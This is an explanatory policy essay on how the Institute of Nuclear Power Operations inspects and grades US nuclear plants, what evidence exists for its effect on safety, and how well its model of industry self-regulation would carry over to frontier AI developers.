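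Every two years, an INPO team of about 20 people inspects each nuclear site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other operators for that one inspection. They spend two weeks at the plant, watching maintenance work and testing the control room crew in a simulator, and several more weeks preparing and writing up their findings. INPO pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so its staff can match the expertise of the people they inspect.

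The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each site from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps the grades from the public, but once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the operators privately and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the event's dinner, the institute congratulates only the plants that got a 1, in front of all the guests.

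Good grades also lower a plant's premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators jointly own and that covers damage at their own sites. No operator has left INPO. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can order a plant to close, and INPO tells it about serious problems. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff were asleep on duty, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown, and an INPO panel condemned the owner's restart plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), describing what appears to be the same case, says INPO orchestrated the dismissals by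 leaking damning information to the NRC.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants have improved greatly since the 1980s. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, gave the oil spill commission figures on the improvement, which World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A typical reactor's annual output rose from 63% of the maximum to 91%. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

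Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every US operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. After Three Mile Island, operators also faced government pressure, gained decades of experience, and had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns to INPO's work, but that result came from a model.

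The lack of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems. About 100 reactors running for 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. Even if such an accident happened once every 4,500 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none would be

e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

Shutdowns and radiation doses are more informative because they change often enough to measure.

The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO "does appear to have helped". The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO makes the present level of safety possible, and called its reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, so he has a reason to praise INPO. Greenpeace objects that INPO discloses nothing to the public and failed to prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2002. The Union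 of Concerned Scientists has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

### The conditions that mattered

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | White House and Seoul AI commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty for a poor performer | Expulsion, which the association never used | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | None |
| Who checks | The company itself | INPO staff and other operators | Nobody with a formal duty to do so |
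| What another member's accident costs | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and claims on a shared insurer | Shared reputation |
| Government backing | No regulator enforced the codes | The NRC can close a plant | The prospect of later laws |

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from sparing it. According to the later studies of certification, an outside check may achieve little if it covers only procedures. INPO's inspectors look at how people actually run the plant, and a bad grade has consequences.

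Shared reputation alone was evidently too weak an incentive for the chemical industry. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. It is harder to satisfy a shared insurer with publicity, because its owners pay for one another's losses. This supports Dattani's proposal for a mutual insurer of AI developers, at least for losses small enough for the members to cover.

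The threat of regulation probably supports all the other pressures. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If the NRC carries out its plan to inspect less, INPO may lose some of its influence over operators that ignore it.

Two programmes are too few to show which condition mattered most. INPO met all the conditions, but it also had an easier job. It oversaw 26 operators in 2011, while the chemical association had about 180 members. Regulation had also reduced competition between electricity companies. Responsible Care might have failed even with a similar insurer and regulator.

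### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear safety, including the framework by Campos and colleagues, and describes the researchers behind this work as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven methods.

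Kapoor (2025), whom *Catastrophic Liability* cites, rejects the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, arguing that, unlike AI, the weapons are centrally controlled by governments, are hard to build because of physical limits, and cause catastrophes that are discrete events. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that it compares AI with civilian power stations. That answers the point about central control, since private companies run many power stations. It answers the other two points less well, because thieves can copy model weights but not reactors, and some harms from AI build up without any single accident.

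AI also changes faster than nuclear power. INPO inspects a small number of known designs at fixed sites, so visiting every two years is sufficient. AI developers release new models every few weeks or months, so inspections every two years would miss most of them. INPO has had trouble with new technology in its own industry. Of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an INPO executive says that reactor developers want to protect their designs, so INPO is negotiating nondisclosure agreements with some of them. AI developers are at least as secretive, and the outside assessors they let in already have to accept redactions.

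A voluntary AI programme could also fail as Responsible Care did without anyone being able to show it, because AI has no agreed measure comparable to pounds of arsenic emitted or the number of automatic reactor shutdowns. King and Lenox could do their study because the law required companies to report emissions of the same chemicals every year, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries.

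International competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. An electricity company in Illinois does not lose customers to a reactor in China, so it loses little by sharing safety lessons. After the Chernobyl disaster, operators formed a world association to share such lessons, and INPO's staff now visit some Chinese plants. AI developers compete worldwide, so one that shares a safety fix or delays a release may help its foreign rivals.

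An article in Lawfare proposes giving AI an industry regulator under federal supervision, like the one for US stockbrokers, with binding rules that the government can change. According to the article, the Frontier Model Forum includes every major frontier developer except xAI, but it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The oil spill commission would probably have wanted a new organisation instead, since it insisted that an industry's safety body be separate from its lobby group. Congress could make xAI join such a regulator, but not a Chinese developer that does no business in the United States.
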